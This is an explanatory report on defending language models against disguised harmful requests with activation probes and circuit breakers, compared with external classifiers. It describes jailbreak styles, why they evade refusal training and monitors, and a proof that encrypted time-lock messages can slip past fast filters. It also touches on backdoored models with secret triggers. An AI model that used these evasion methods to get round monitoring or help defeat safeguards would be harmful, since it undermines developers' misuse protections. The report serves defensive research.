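# Using a language model's own internal recognition of harm to block misuse

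## The problem of disguised harmful requests, and the terms needed to follow it

Companies that offer language models to the public train them to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help making a chemical weapon. People get around the refusals by disguising their requests. To answer a disguised request, a model usually has to work out what it is about, which leaves traces in the numbers the model computes before answering. Researchers have built two kinds of defense that use these traces. Probes are small classifiers that read the numbers and flag signs of harm. Representation rerouting, better known as "circuit breakers", retrains the model so that its processing of harmful material breaks down before it produces a usable answer. Both rely on the protected model (the model that serves users and whose misuse the developer wants to prevent) to recognize harm, while other safeguards use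 a second model.

### From text to activations

A language model computes with numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens (short words, pieces of longer words, and punctuation marks) and replaces each token with a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer combines the vector at each token with information from the vectors at earlier tokens and computes a new vector, using weights, which are numbers fixed by training. A vector that started out representing only the word "bank" can therefore, several layers later, also represent the fact that the earlier text was about a river. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process, producing the answer one token at a time.

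The vectors that the layers compute are the model's activations, also called its internal representations. Each layer computes one for each token, so a 1,000-token prompt produces 50,000 of them in a 50-layer model. Researchers don't have to use them all, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used the vectors from a single layer near the middle of Google's model. The system ordinarily discards activations after using them, according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Some activations contain the harm representation, which is information that an outside program can use to tell that a request or an answer is harmful.

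### Refusal training, and why jailbreaks get past it

A model learns from an enormous body of general text, which includes hazardous chemistry. In refusal training, which comes afterwards, developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, until it normally declines such requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help with a harmful request despite this training.

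*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for why disguised harmful requests work, and people in the field still use them. Under "competing objectives", training to be helpful conflicts with training to refuse, and the wording of the request leads the model to help. Under "mismatched generalization", the request takes a form that general training covered but refusal training did not, so the model can understand the request and still fail to refuse it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes this mismatch to the difference in the amount of training data. A model's general abilities come from vast amounts of data and carry over to new forms, while safety training uses comparatively little and tends to overfit to the patterns in it.

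Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they guard, which they called "safety-capability parity", and argued that making models bigger would not achieve this by itself. Later figures fit their view. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that a model's capability scores correlated only weakly with its resistance to jailbreaks, accounting for about a tenth of the variation.

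The jailbreaks that worry developers most are universal ones, where a single strategy works on most harmful requests in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains why. A novice who wants to make a weapon has many questions to ask and lacks the expertise to check the answers, so a trick that occasionally works on one question is of little use. A universal jailbreak in effect gives the novice a model with no safeguards. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, but attacks have become slower for some models and subjects. The expert time the testers needed to find one for biological misuse rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart. Davies gave figures of ten minutes and seven hours for what looks like the same comparison.

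### What a second model adds, and where it falls short

If refusal training leaves gaps, a developer can add an external classifier, a separate language model that checks the text going into or out of the protected model for harmful content. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers of early 2025. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate thousands of example requests and answers from it. They varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in known jailbreak styles, then trained two classifiers on them. One checked the prompt, and the other scored the answer at every token as it appeared, so that the system could cut off a harmful answer partway through.

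Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that could get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so the team built a lighter version, in which classifiers made from the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a test of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is within statistical noise.

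The system did worse in a public demonstration in February 2025. It held for five days against 339 participants, but on the last two days four of them got through all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers, because they could see at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. A company defending a real product could have patched them.

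These results make the 2025 system a strong baseline, but it increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. This extra computing is required for every exchange, though nearly all exchanges are harmless. Kramár and colleagues point out that a monitor as capable as the protected model could double the computing needed. Developers therefore use a smaller model as the monitor, but it may miss a disguise that the protected model can interpret.

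Experiments support that worry. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five sizes on the same data and found that larger ones caught more jailbreaks at the same rate of false alarms. Among classifiers that read prompts, larger ones also lost less accuracy when the jailbreaks differed from those in training. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some possible models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to make but take at least a set amount of computing time to solve. If a prompt hides its instruction in such a puzzle, a model with enough computing time can recover the instruction, but the faster filter cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

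The theorem covers only some possible models. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, and the proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. The theorem also doesn't establish how often real filters miss disguised requests. In Anthropic's test, classifiers built on Haiku, a weaker model than Sonnet, still stopped over 95% of the attempts. The gap in ability between the filter and the model it guards matters for the attempts that get through, and a determined attacker will look for those cases.

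### Reusing the protected model's computation

Probes address both weaknesses by removing the need for a second model to read the request. The protected model has to process the request anyway, so its activations already exist, and a probe only runs a small calculation on them. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put the added computing at roughly 0.1% of the protected model's own, a figure they call illustrative because the real one depends on confidential details of the model. The hoped-for gain in accuracy depends on the protected model recognizing what a disguised request is really about. If it does, its activations should reflect that, and a probe could detect it where a weaker model reading the same text would not. The probe does not change the protected model. It produces a score, and the developer decides what happens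 when the score is high.

Representation rerouting changes the activations themselves. The developer fine-tunes the protected model so that, on harmful content, its activations move away from their previous direction and no longer lead to a coherent harmful answer. The method doesn't flag harmful exchanges or require a second program, so it adds almost no computation to each exchange. Cunningham and colleagues list its drawbacks as a risk of side effects on the model's general performance, less freedom to patch the defense later, and added complexity in an already complicated training process. In early 2025, Sharma and colleagues thought it unclear whether either probes or rerouting could match external classifiers against universal jailbreaks on their own.

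### Counting errors

One measure for comparing such defenses is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Success rates from different tests are hard to compare because the tests set different thresholds for counting an answer as harmful. In the bounty program for the 2025 prototype, an answer had to contain at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. In the automated tests of the lighter version, an answer had to cover only a quarter of the topics, including at least two harmful ones.

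A success rate per attempt also understates the risk, because attackers can try again. At 4.4% per attempt, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 36% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent. People learn from failures, which raises the true figure, but some requests are hard to get through under any disguise, which lowers it. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past safeguards around half the time. The report presents that finding alongside figures on prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), so it may not apply exactly to jailbreaks.

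A detector gives each exchange a score and flags those that score above the detection threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises the false positive rate.

Because harmful exchanges are rare, even a very low false positive rate produces a lot of false alarms. Take 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and a detector that catches 95% of the harmful ones with a false positive rate of 0.1%:

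| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless (999,900) | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

The detector catches 95 cases of misuse and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in eleven of its flags is correct. If its false positive rate were 1%, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

The 0.1% in the example is a realistic setting. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tuned their thresholds so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. But the rate depends heavily on the harmless material used to measure it. Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds to let it rise by up to five percentage points on OR-Bench, a test set full of harmless requests that look dangerous. They also found that false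 alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

The effect of a false alarm depends on how the system responds to a flag. If it refuses every flagged request, it turns away about 1,000 innocent users. It can instead use what engineers call a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a slower, more accurate one. In the example, the second detector would check about 1,100 exchanges instead of a million, and most of the innocent users would never notice. The five harmful exchanges that the first detector missed would never reach the second.

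### What an attacker may have

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker knew and could access. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's knowledge. In a black-box attack, the attacker can send queries and read the replies but knows little or nothing else about the system. This describes attacks on hosted models such as Claude or Gemini, which run on the company's machines. Users reach them through a website or a programming interface. The attacker has only text access and cannot reach any probes or classifiers the company runs, although each refusal reveals a little about where the threshold lies.

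A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its weights. Anyone who downloads an openly released model has its weights and can do things that no hosted service permits, such as an embedding-space attack, which alters the input vectors directly instead of choosing words. The downloader can also retrain the model, or run it without the probe or classifier that its developer recommends. For open models, rerouting therefore has an advantage over probes, because the defense is part of the weights, although further training can remove it. Davies estimated that openly released models are about fifteen times easier to compromise than closed systems.

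An attacker can know how a defense works without having access to the model's weights. An adaptive attack is designed against the specific defense being tested, and someone with only a chat window can mount one after reading the company's publications. NIST warns that defenses in this field have often done well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones, and it asks for tests with strong adaptive attacks. Many favourable results for probes come from easier conditions. In the representation re-use study, for example, Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on prompts from people who had been attacking other Claude models and didn't know about the probes. They caution that probes might do worse than separate classifiers against an attacker who knew about them.

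## The argument that a model which answers a disguised request must recognise it

Probes and representation rerouting both depend on a claim about what happens inside the protected model when a jailbreak succeeds. Set out step by step, the argument is:

1. A model can give a useful answer to a disguised request only if it decodes the request.
2. The decoding leaves a harm representation in the activations.
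3. A jailbreak suppresses the refusal without erasing the harm representation.
4. A detector that reads the harm representation therefore understands disguises as well as the model does.

If this is right, a probe can detect any disguise that the model can decode, and a disguise that the model cannot decode gets attackers no useful answer. An external classifier does not give this assurance.

Researchers often write that a model "recognizes" harm or "believes" a request is harmful. These words refer to a measured similarity between the model's activations on that request and its activations on requests that people have labelled harmful.

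### Decoding the request

Premise 1 is close to a matter of logic. A model that hasn't worked out which substance a user is asking about can only give correct instructions for making it by luck. There is also indirect evidence from *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested two sizes of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 with a jailbreak that disguises requests as computer code. The jailbreak succeeded on 35% of requests to the version with 8 billion parameters (weights) and 69% of requests to the version with 70 billion. *HARC* attributes the difference to the larger model's better understanding of such prompts. This fits the premise, although the comparison wasn't designed to test it.

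The premise applies only to useful answers, but many published success rates count any response that isn't a refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of one type of jailbreak, checked what the non-refusals contained. In three of the models it tested, between 69% and 95% of the non-refusals gave substantive help. In the remaining non-refusals, the model may not have decoded any of the request.

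The premise requires the model to represent what the user is asking for, but not that the request is dangerous or forbidden. The model could finish decoding the request before it writes the first word of the answer, or decode it gradually while writing, and the premise would be met either way.

### Finding harm in the activations

The usual way to look for a harm representation is to look for a direction. Each activation marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, one for each of its numbers. Researchers choose a layer and a token position, average the activations over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

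*v*(harm) = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

The result is a vector pointing from the average activation for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones. The further a new request's activation lies in that direction, the more the request resembles the harmful examples.

Simple classifiers find such differences easily. *NeuroBreak* (2025) trained one at each layer of a model, using 3,600 examples from a set that included jailbreaks, and tested them on 400 others. Accuracy was 76% in the weakest early layer and peaked at 93% in the later layers. Accuracy should rise in this way if the model computes harmfulness from the text and single words are not enough to reveal it.

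But high accuracy doesn't prove that the classifier detects harm, because subtracting two averages picks up everything that distinguishes the two sets, including topic, length and the way the requests end. A better test uses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "how to kill the lights in my room". In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected requests like this that models wrongly refuse because of their wording. At the last token of the request, the activations mostly lay closer to the harmless average than to the harmful one. This is good evidence for premise 2 on plainly worded requests, because it shows that the activations reflected more than alarming vocabulary.

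### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Premise 3 requires recognition and refusal to be separate inside the model, since otherwise a jailbreak that removed the refusal would remove the recognition too. Early results left this unclear. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, subtracted averages as above and found one direction in each chat model that controlled refusal. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. They refused far fewer when that direction was removed from their activations, and they refused harmless requests when it was added. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, although pushing activations along any of them had much the same effect on behavior.

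The models that Arditi and colleagues studied refused almost every harmful request, so the direction could have represented either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by looking at different tokens. Chat software adds a few tokens after each user message to mark the end of the user's turn. Without these closing tokens, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% in Alibaba's Qwen2. Part of the refusal therefore seems to form at the closing tokens, after the model has read the whole request.

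They then compared activations at the end of the request with activations at the end of the closing tokens. At the end of the request, harmful requests mostly grouped together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the end of the closing tokens, requests grouped by whether the model refused them, so harmful requests that it accepted lay near the harmless ones. The two positions gave largely unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, averaged about 0.1 in Llama 2.

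Two different directions can still have the same effect, so Zhao and colleagues also ran a causal test. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, telling it to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request. When they pushed the activations along the harm direction, the answer tended to flip to "Certainly", but when they pushed along the refusal direction, it generally stayed "No". The harm direction thus changed the model's judgment of the request, while the refusal direction mainly made it more likely to produce words of refusal.

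In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The model began to accept harmful requests it hadn't seen, but its harm reading on them hardly changed. Premise 3 predicts this result when someone trains the refusal away.

A later paper, *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026), reported an even cleaner separation, but in November 2026 Mitra added a note stating that errors in the evaluation code leave its empirical results unsupported. Mitra had trained probes on the first five tokens of the answer in seven open models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. The reported cosine similarity between the probe's direction and the refusal direction was within 0.04 of zero in six models and 0.11 in the seventh. (For two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, it typically differs from zero by about 0.0125.) Even if a corrected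 analysis reproduced these figures, they would show only that the probe detects something other than refusal, because a direction unrelated to harm would also score near zero.

Mitra maintains that a theoretical result in the paper still holds. A defense that acts only when the activations at one layer don't look benign cannot stop an attack that makes them look benign there. This is true almost by definition. Whether real attacks can do this is an empirical question, and Mitra's experiments on it are among those affected by the errors. The same reasoning applies to Mitra's own probe, which also reads a single layer.

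### What jailbreaks do to the harm signal

Separate directions make premise 3 possible, but whether it is true depends on what jailbreaks do. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes an experiment in which the attack targeted only the refusal signal. The attack produced candidate jailbreaks for 98 of 100 harmful requests. A detector that looked for toxic content in the activations flagged 91 of them, and its detection rate stayed above 92% in every other configuration. The premise holds well for attacks of this kind. An attacker who also targets the harm representation is a harder case, which later sections discuss.

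Ordinary jailbreaks turn out to be more varied. Chua and colleagues measured harm and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B for successful jailbreaks of three types, both in the prompt and over the first 32 tokens of the answer:

| Jailbreak | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Harm signal in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | present | suppressed | strong |
| Rewording | reversed | present | strong |
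| Disguise as code | near zero | near zero | moderate |

Only the role-play jailbreak fits premise 3. After a rewording jailbreak, the model's harm reading was lower than it was for ordinary harmless prompts. Chua and colleagues suggest that the rewording makes requests resemble educational or safety-minded questions. Requests disguised as code also had harmless readings in Qwen 2.5. Zhao and colleagues had earlier found that persuasion sometimes made the harm reading negative, while other jailbreaks often left it high.

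*HARC* concludes that the model recognizes harmful content while generating it, even when it failed to recognize the request as harmful. The measurements support this for role-play and rewording but are less convincing for code, and the paper describes the code results inconsistently. Its main analysis reports a moderate signal in the answer, while its limitations section treats code disguises as fully benign to the model in both the request and the answer.

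Waiting for the answer reduces a probe's advantage over an external classifier that reads the output, because the classifier can also detect harmful instructions once the model starts writing them in plain language. The probe is most useful while the request is still disguised, but the harm signal is least reliable then. If the answer is also disguised, the probe keeps its advantage, but it has to handle cases like the code jailbreak, where the signal was weak.

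*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) studied five models from three families and found that jailbreaks can succeed by suppressing internal features that refusal depends on. Restoring any one of these features rarely brought the refusal back. This also counts against premise 3, but only to the extent that the suppressed features carry the information that a request is harmful. If they instead connect that information to refusal, the result is what the premise predicts.

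Results from one model may also not fully apply to another. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to 75 small models, pretrained on 25 datasets with three random seeds each. Changing only the order of the safety-training examples left copies of a pretrained model vulnerable to almost exactly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was only 0.811 between models pretrained on the same data with different seeds. The study measured refusals, not activations, and its models had at most 1 billion parameters. Still, a developer would be unwise to assume that its own model matches the table above.

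So premise 3 is too strong, because a jailbreak can remove the harm signal from the model's representation of the request, at least along the directions that researchers have measured. The evidence better supports a weaker premise, that for many jailbreaks the signal is present at some point between the request and the end of the answer.

### From information to a working detector

Premise 4 doesn't follow from the others, even if they are all true. The activations limit the information a detector can extract about how the model interpreted the request, but the detector's training examples determine which of that information it does extract.

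The detector that Zhao and colleagues built shows how large the gap can be. It compares a new request's activations with the averages of 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples and flags the request if they are closer to the harmful average. They tried it on prompts that had already jailbroken the model, alongside Llama Guard 3, an external classifier from Meta of about the same size as the protected models. The figures are the share of these prompts that each one flagged:

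| Protected model | Type of jailbreak | Detector on activations | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Persuasion | 42% | 0% |
| Llama 3 | Persuasion | 65% | 7% |
| Qwen2 | Persuasion | 75% | 18% |
| Llama 2 | Fixed template | 100% | 76% |
| Llama 3 | Fixed template | 100% | 50% |
| Qwen2 | Fixed template | 54% | 91% |

The persuasion results are partly what we would expect if the argument were right. The separate model missed almost all of these prompts, while the detector caught many of them from the protected model's own activations. But the detector still missed between a quarter and well over half, even though the protected model had answered every one. In the last row, the external classifier did much better than the detector, so the text did contain evidence of harm. Either Qwen2 did not represent that evidence, or it did so somewhere the detector did not read.

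This detector was about as simple as one could build, and a probe trained on more varied examples might do better. Premise 4 is defensible if it claims only that a detector on the activations *can* catch disguises that defeat a separate model of similar size. Testing whether the detector keeps pace as the protected model grows more capable would require experiments with models of different sizes.

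### Why a weaker filter can fail in principle

Ball and colleagues' theorem about fast filters sharpens the contrast with external filters. They prove it by constructing a model that no fast filter can protect.

The construction hides a message in ordinary text. When a language model writes, random numbers determine which of the likely tokens it picks. The attacker's prompt generator replaces these numbers with an encrypted instruction and a puzzle whose solution is the key. Encrypted data looks random to anyone without the key, so a filter without time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the resulting prompt from an innocent one. The specially built model recovers the encrypted instruction and the puzzle from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out.

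The puzzle is to compute *r*^(2^*t*) modulo *n*, where *n* is the product of two secret primes. This means squaring *r* repeatedly, *t* times. Whoever chose the primes can take a shortcut, but as far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and extra processors don't help. The attacker sets *t* so that the model has time to finish but the filter doesn't.

The theorem relies on the puzzles and the filter's shorter computing time. It also assumes that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a message in, and that the filter's designers can only query the model, not inspect its weights or internal computation. Ball and colleagues show that even filters with more computing power than the model fail if the model has a secret key to decrypt the attacker's messages. That requires a model built to cooperate with attackers, which is a different problem from misuse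 of a model whose developer wants to prevent it.

They prove a separate result for filters that read the answer. In this result, an "oracle" judges harm. It represents the answer's consequences in the world, and neither the model nor the filter can consult it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that this separation is essential, because an oracle that anyone could compute would itself be a filter. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to see. Their hard case is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. Explicit instructions for a weapon are much closer to the easy case, so this result has little bearing on the misuse that worries developers most.

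Popular accounts have overstated the theorem. The Quanta Magazine headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) covers every kind of protection, but the theorem does not rule out detectors that read the model's internals.

The theorem supports probes only in part. The built model has to hold the decrypted instruction in its internal state before it can act on it, so premise 1 is true of it by design. A detector applied at the right place and time could find the instruction there. But the theorem doesn't prove that such a detector exists for every model, and another construction suggests that some models would defeat it. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes models that misbehave on a secret set of inputs, and argues from standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient probe can predict which inputs belong to the set. This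 proof concerns misaligned models, not disguised requests. It also treats the model's computation of the trigger as a black box, whereas probes are meant to examine a model's internal computation.

NIST has announced another proof, similar to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adaptive prompt. NIST concludes that developers should keep monitoring and updating their defenses.

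### Objections to the argument as a whole

A model can decode a request perfectly and still not represent it as harmful, because harmfulness depends on a policy and on what the user intends. One company may forbid a chemistry question that another allows, and a model can answer it without knowing either company's rule. Chua and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own method, whose gains depend on what the model already represents as harmful.

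The best reply is that a detector needs the content of the request, not the model's verdict on it, and the developer can supply the policy through the labels on the training examples. The activations do seem to hold more than a single verdict, since Zhao and colleagues found different harm directions for different categories of risk. This reply answers the part of the objection about policy but not the part about purpose. If a toxicologist and a poisoner type the same words, the model computes the same activations, so no probe can tell the two apart. An external classifier reading the same text has the same limit, so both have difficulty with legitimate work on dangerous topics.

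Another objection is that a probe may read information that the model never uses. This doesn't matter for raising an alarm, which needs only a reliable sign of harm, but it does matter once attackers adapt. If the model's answer depends on the information, an attacker who erases it also ruins the answer. Otherwise, the attacker may be able to erase it and still get a useful answer.

The experimental results are mixed. When Zhao and colleagues asked the model about harm, pushing along the harm direction changed its reply, so the model does use the information for some purposes. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* calls the harm direction "a real but partial handle" on refusal. In its two comparisons, restoring that direction brought refusals back more often than a random change of the same size, by 34 and 17 percentage points. But adding the direction during an attack did not selectively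 restore refusals at any setting tried. Both studies tested whether the model uses the harm representation to judge or refuse requests, whereas the argument requires that the model use it to write the harmful answer. The rewording jailbreak suggests that the model can write such an answer without a harm signal in the prompt.

The stronger reply goes back to premise 1. The answer depends on the content of the request, such as the substance and the procedure, so a probe trained to detect that content would rely on something the attacker cannot remove without losing the answer. The reply is sound in principle, but a developer can't assume that a given probe has learned to detect the content rather than an easier signal that happens to accompany it.

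The objection with the least satisfactory answer is that a user might split a harmful request into questions that are each harmless on their own, then combine the answers. If the model never handles the whole task, it need not represent that task as harmful. Premise 1 is still true of each part, but it doesn't help detect the misuse.

If the questions are all in a single conversation, the model can still represent what they add up to, because its activations at each new token draw on everything earlier. It may need to do so if a later answer builds on earlier ones, and a probe that reads the whole conversation could then detect this. However, Chua and colleagues note that some attacks spread over several turns get past even strong defenses based on internal representations. When the parts are in separate conversations, or go to different companies' models, no single set of activations contains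 the whole request. Only a record of what each user has asked over time could connect them, and no company has that record for questions put to its competitors.

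## How a probe reads harm from the model's activations

Zhao and colleagues' detector treats every difference between its harmful and harmless averages as a sign of harm. A probe instead learns from labelled examples which differences to rely on. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds the results, and training adjusts the weights so that the sum separates harmful examples from harmless ones as well as possible. A probe that does only this multiplication and addition is called a linear probe.

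### Building a probe

The developer first collects exchanges and labels each one harmful or harmless. Few real users ask for weapons instructions, so language models write most of the examples, as they did for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues used an early version of that training set, with about 70,000 prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. A strong classifier can label the exchanges. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used as labels the probabilities that a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4 assigned to each exchange, and found that yes-or-no labels worked about as well.

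The developer then runs the examples through the protected model and records the activations. Researchers differ on which layers to use. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, an OpenAI study, Tillman and Mossing (2025) got the best results about three quarters of the way through GPT-4o. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues joined the activations from every layer into one long vector, which in Llama 3.3 70B would have 80 × 8,192 numbers, or about 655,000, for each token. They found that moving their activations in and out of storage took far longer than recomputing them, so they recomputed them during training.

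Fitting the probe is ordinary logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no questions:

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *h* is the activation, *w* is the list of weights, and *w*·*h* is the sum of each number in *h* times its weight. Adding the constant *b* gives the score *z*, which can be any number. The function σ converts *z* to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, +4 becomes 0.98 and −4 becomes 0.02.

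Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the average loss small. The loss is −log *p* for a harmful example and −log(1 − *p*) for a harmless one. A harmful example that scores +4 adds only 0.02, but one that scores −4 adds 4.02, so confident mistakes raise the loss most. Because a probe has thousands of weights, it can fit chance patterns in the training set, and developers usually penalize large weights to discourage this. McKenzie and colleagues needed at most two hours on a single graphics processor to train a probe from saved activations.

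*p* can't be read as the chance that a real request is harmful, because half of the training prompts in the representation re-use study were harmful and almost no real traffic is. The developer therefore picks the alarm threshold by testing the probe on harmless conversations. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, the developer runs the probe on 10,000 of them and sets the threshold so that only ten score above it. When a new exchange scores above the threshold, the system can refuse, cut the answer off, or pass the exchange to a classifier that uses more compute.

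### Judging the prompt once or following the answer

A probe can judge the prompt before the model writes anything, which lets the system refuse without revealing any of the answer. Cunningham and colleagues built theirs this way, partly because prompts account for the great majority of the tokens that a deployed model processes. But a probe that checks only the prompt will miss jailbreaks like the rewording attack that Chua and colleagues measured, where the harm signal appeared only in the answer.

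Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead had their probe produce a new score at every token as the model wrote. Each score reflects both the request and the answer so far, and computing it causes no delay. A separate classifier would run at least one step behind.

Scoring every token creates many more chances for a false alarm. If a probe wrongly fires on one harmless token in 10,000, independently each time, a detector that stops an answer at the first high score would interrupt about 9.5% of harmless 1,000-token answers. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would differ, but such a detector needs a way to ignore isolated high scores.

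### Combining the scores of many tokens

The simplest way to combine scores is to average them over all *T* tokens:

*z*(mean) = (1/*T*) × (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₜ)

with the sum running to the last token. Since the probe is linear, averaging the activations first and scoring the average gives the same result. Each training example then shrinks to a single vector, which makes a mean probe easy to fit.

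The mean can miss a small amount of harmful text in a long input. If 1,980 tokens of a 2,000-token input score −4 and 20 consecutive tokens score +4, the mean is (1,980 × −4 + 20 × 4) / 2,000 = −3.92, which σ turns into about 0.02. A harmless input of the same kind would have a mean of −4, so the harmful passage raises the mean by only 0.08. Ordinary harmless inputs differ from one another by far more than that, so no sensible threshold would catch the passage. If the same 20 tokens were in a 40-token input whose other tokens scored −4, the mean would be 0 and the probability 0.5.

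One remedy is to average over a short window that slides along the text. A 16-token window fits inside the harmful passage, and its average reaches +4.

Another is an exponential moving average, which updates a running value at each token:

*m*(*t*) = α × *s*(*t*) + (1 − α) × *m*(*t* − 1)

where *s*(*t*) is the new token's score and α sets how quickly the running value forgets the past. The final verdict is the highest value that *m* reaches anywhere in the text. With α = 0.5, each new token counts for half and everything before it for the other half. In the example, *m* has settled at −4 by the time the harmful passage begins, then rises to 0, 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 over the first five harmful tokens.

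| Way of combining the scores | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 2,000 tokens | −3.92 | 0.02 |
| Mean of a 16-token window inside the passage | 4.00 | 0.98 |
| Moving average after five harmful tokens | 3.75 | 0.98 |

Cunningham and colleagues also used α = 0.5 but applied σ to each token's score before averaging. In the example, their version would reach about 0.95 after five harmful tokens. The order matters more when a single token gets an unusually high score. One token at +12 among tokens at −4 would raise a moving average of raw scores to +4, as high as a sustained harmful passage would. Applying σ first caps each token's score at 1, so the same token would raise the average only to about 0.51.

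They trained the moving-average probe on averages over whole prompts, like the mean probe, but then applied it to individual tokens. Single tokens vary much more than averages do, so the researchers had to penalize large weights 100 times more strongly than for a probe that reads only the last token. The moving-average probe still did clearly better than the mean probe on their test prompts.

The fewer tokens a window or moving average covers, the more easily a harmless but odd phrase can set it off. A longer window is steadier but dilutes short harmful passages, just as the mean does. If only eight consecutive tokens in the example had scored +4, the 16-token window would have reached only 0.

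### Asking the model a question first

The methods so far use whatever the model happened to compute while handling the conversation. The suffix probe gives the model something extra to do. Cunningham and colleagues appended a passage asking whether the conversation contained information enabling biological harm, with a warning that it might use code words or fiction. The passage ended partway through a reply, with the words "The dialog was". The probe then read only the activation at the final token *T*:

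*p* = σ(*w*·*h*(*T*) + *b*)

The model is about to output a verdict at that point, so information about harm from anywhere in the conversation should have collected there. The probe also always reads the same position after the same words, which removes much of the variation found across ordinary tokens.

The suffix probe takes more computing than an ordinary probe because the protected model must process the added text. Cunningham and colleagues put the extra computing at roughly 3% of the model's own, against roughly 0.1% for the mean and moving-average probes. The model also has to finish processing the question before it can start its answer. The suffix probe did about as well as the moving-average probe, so the extra computing brought little benefit on those prompts.

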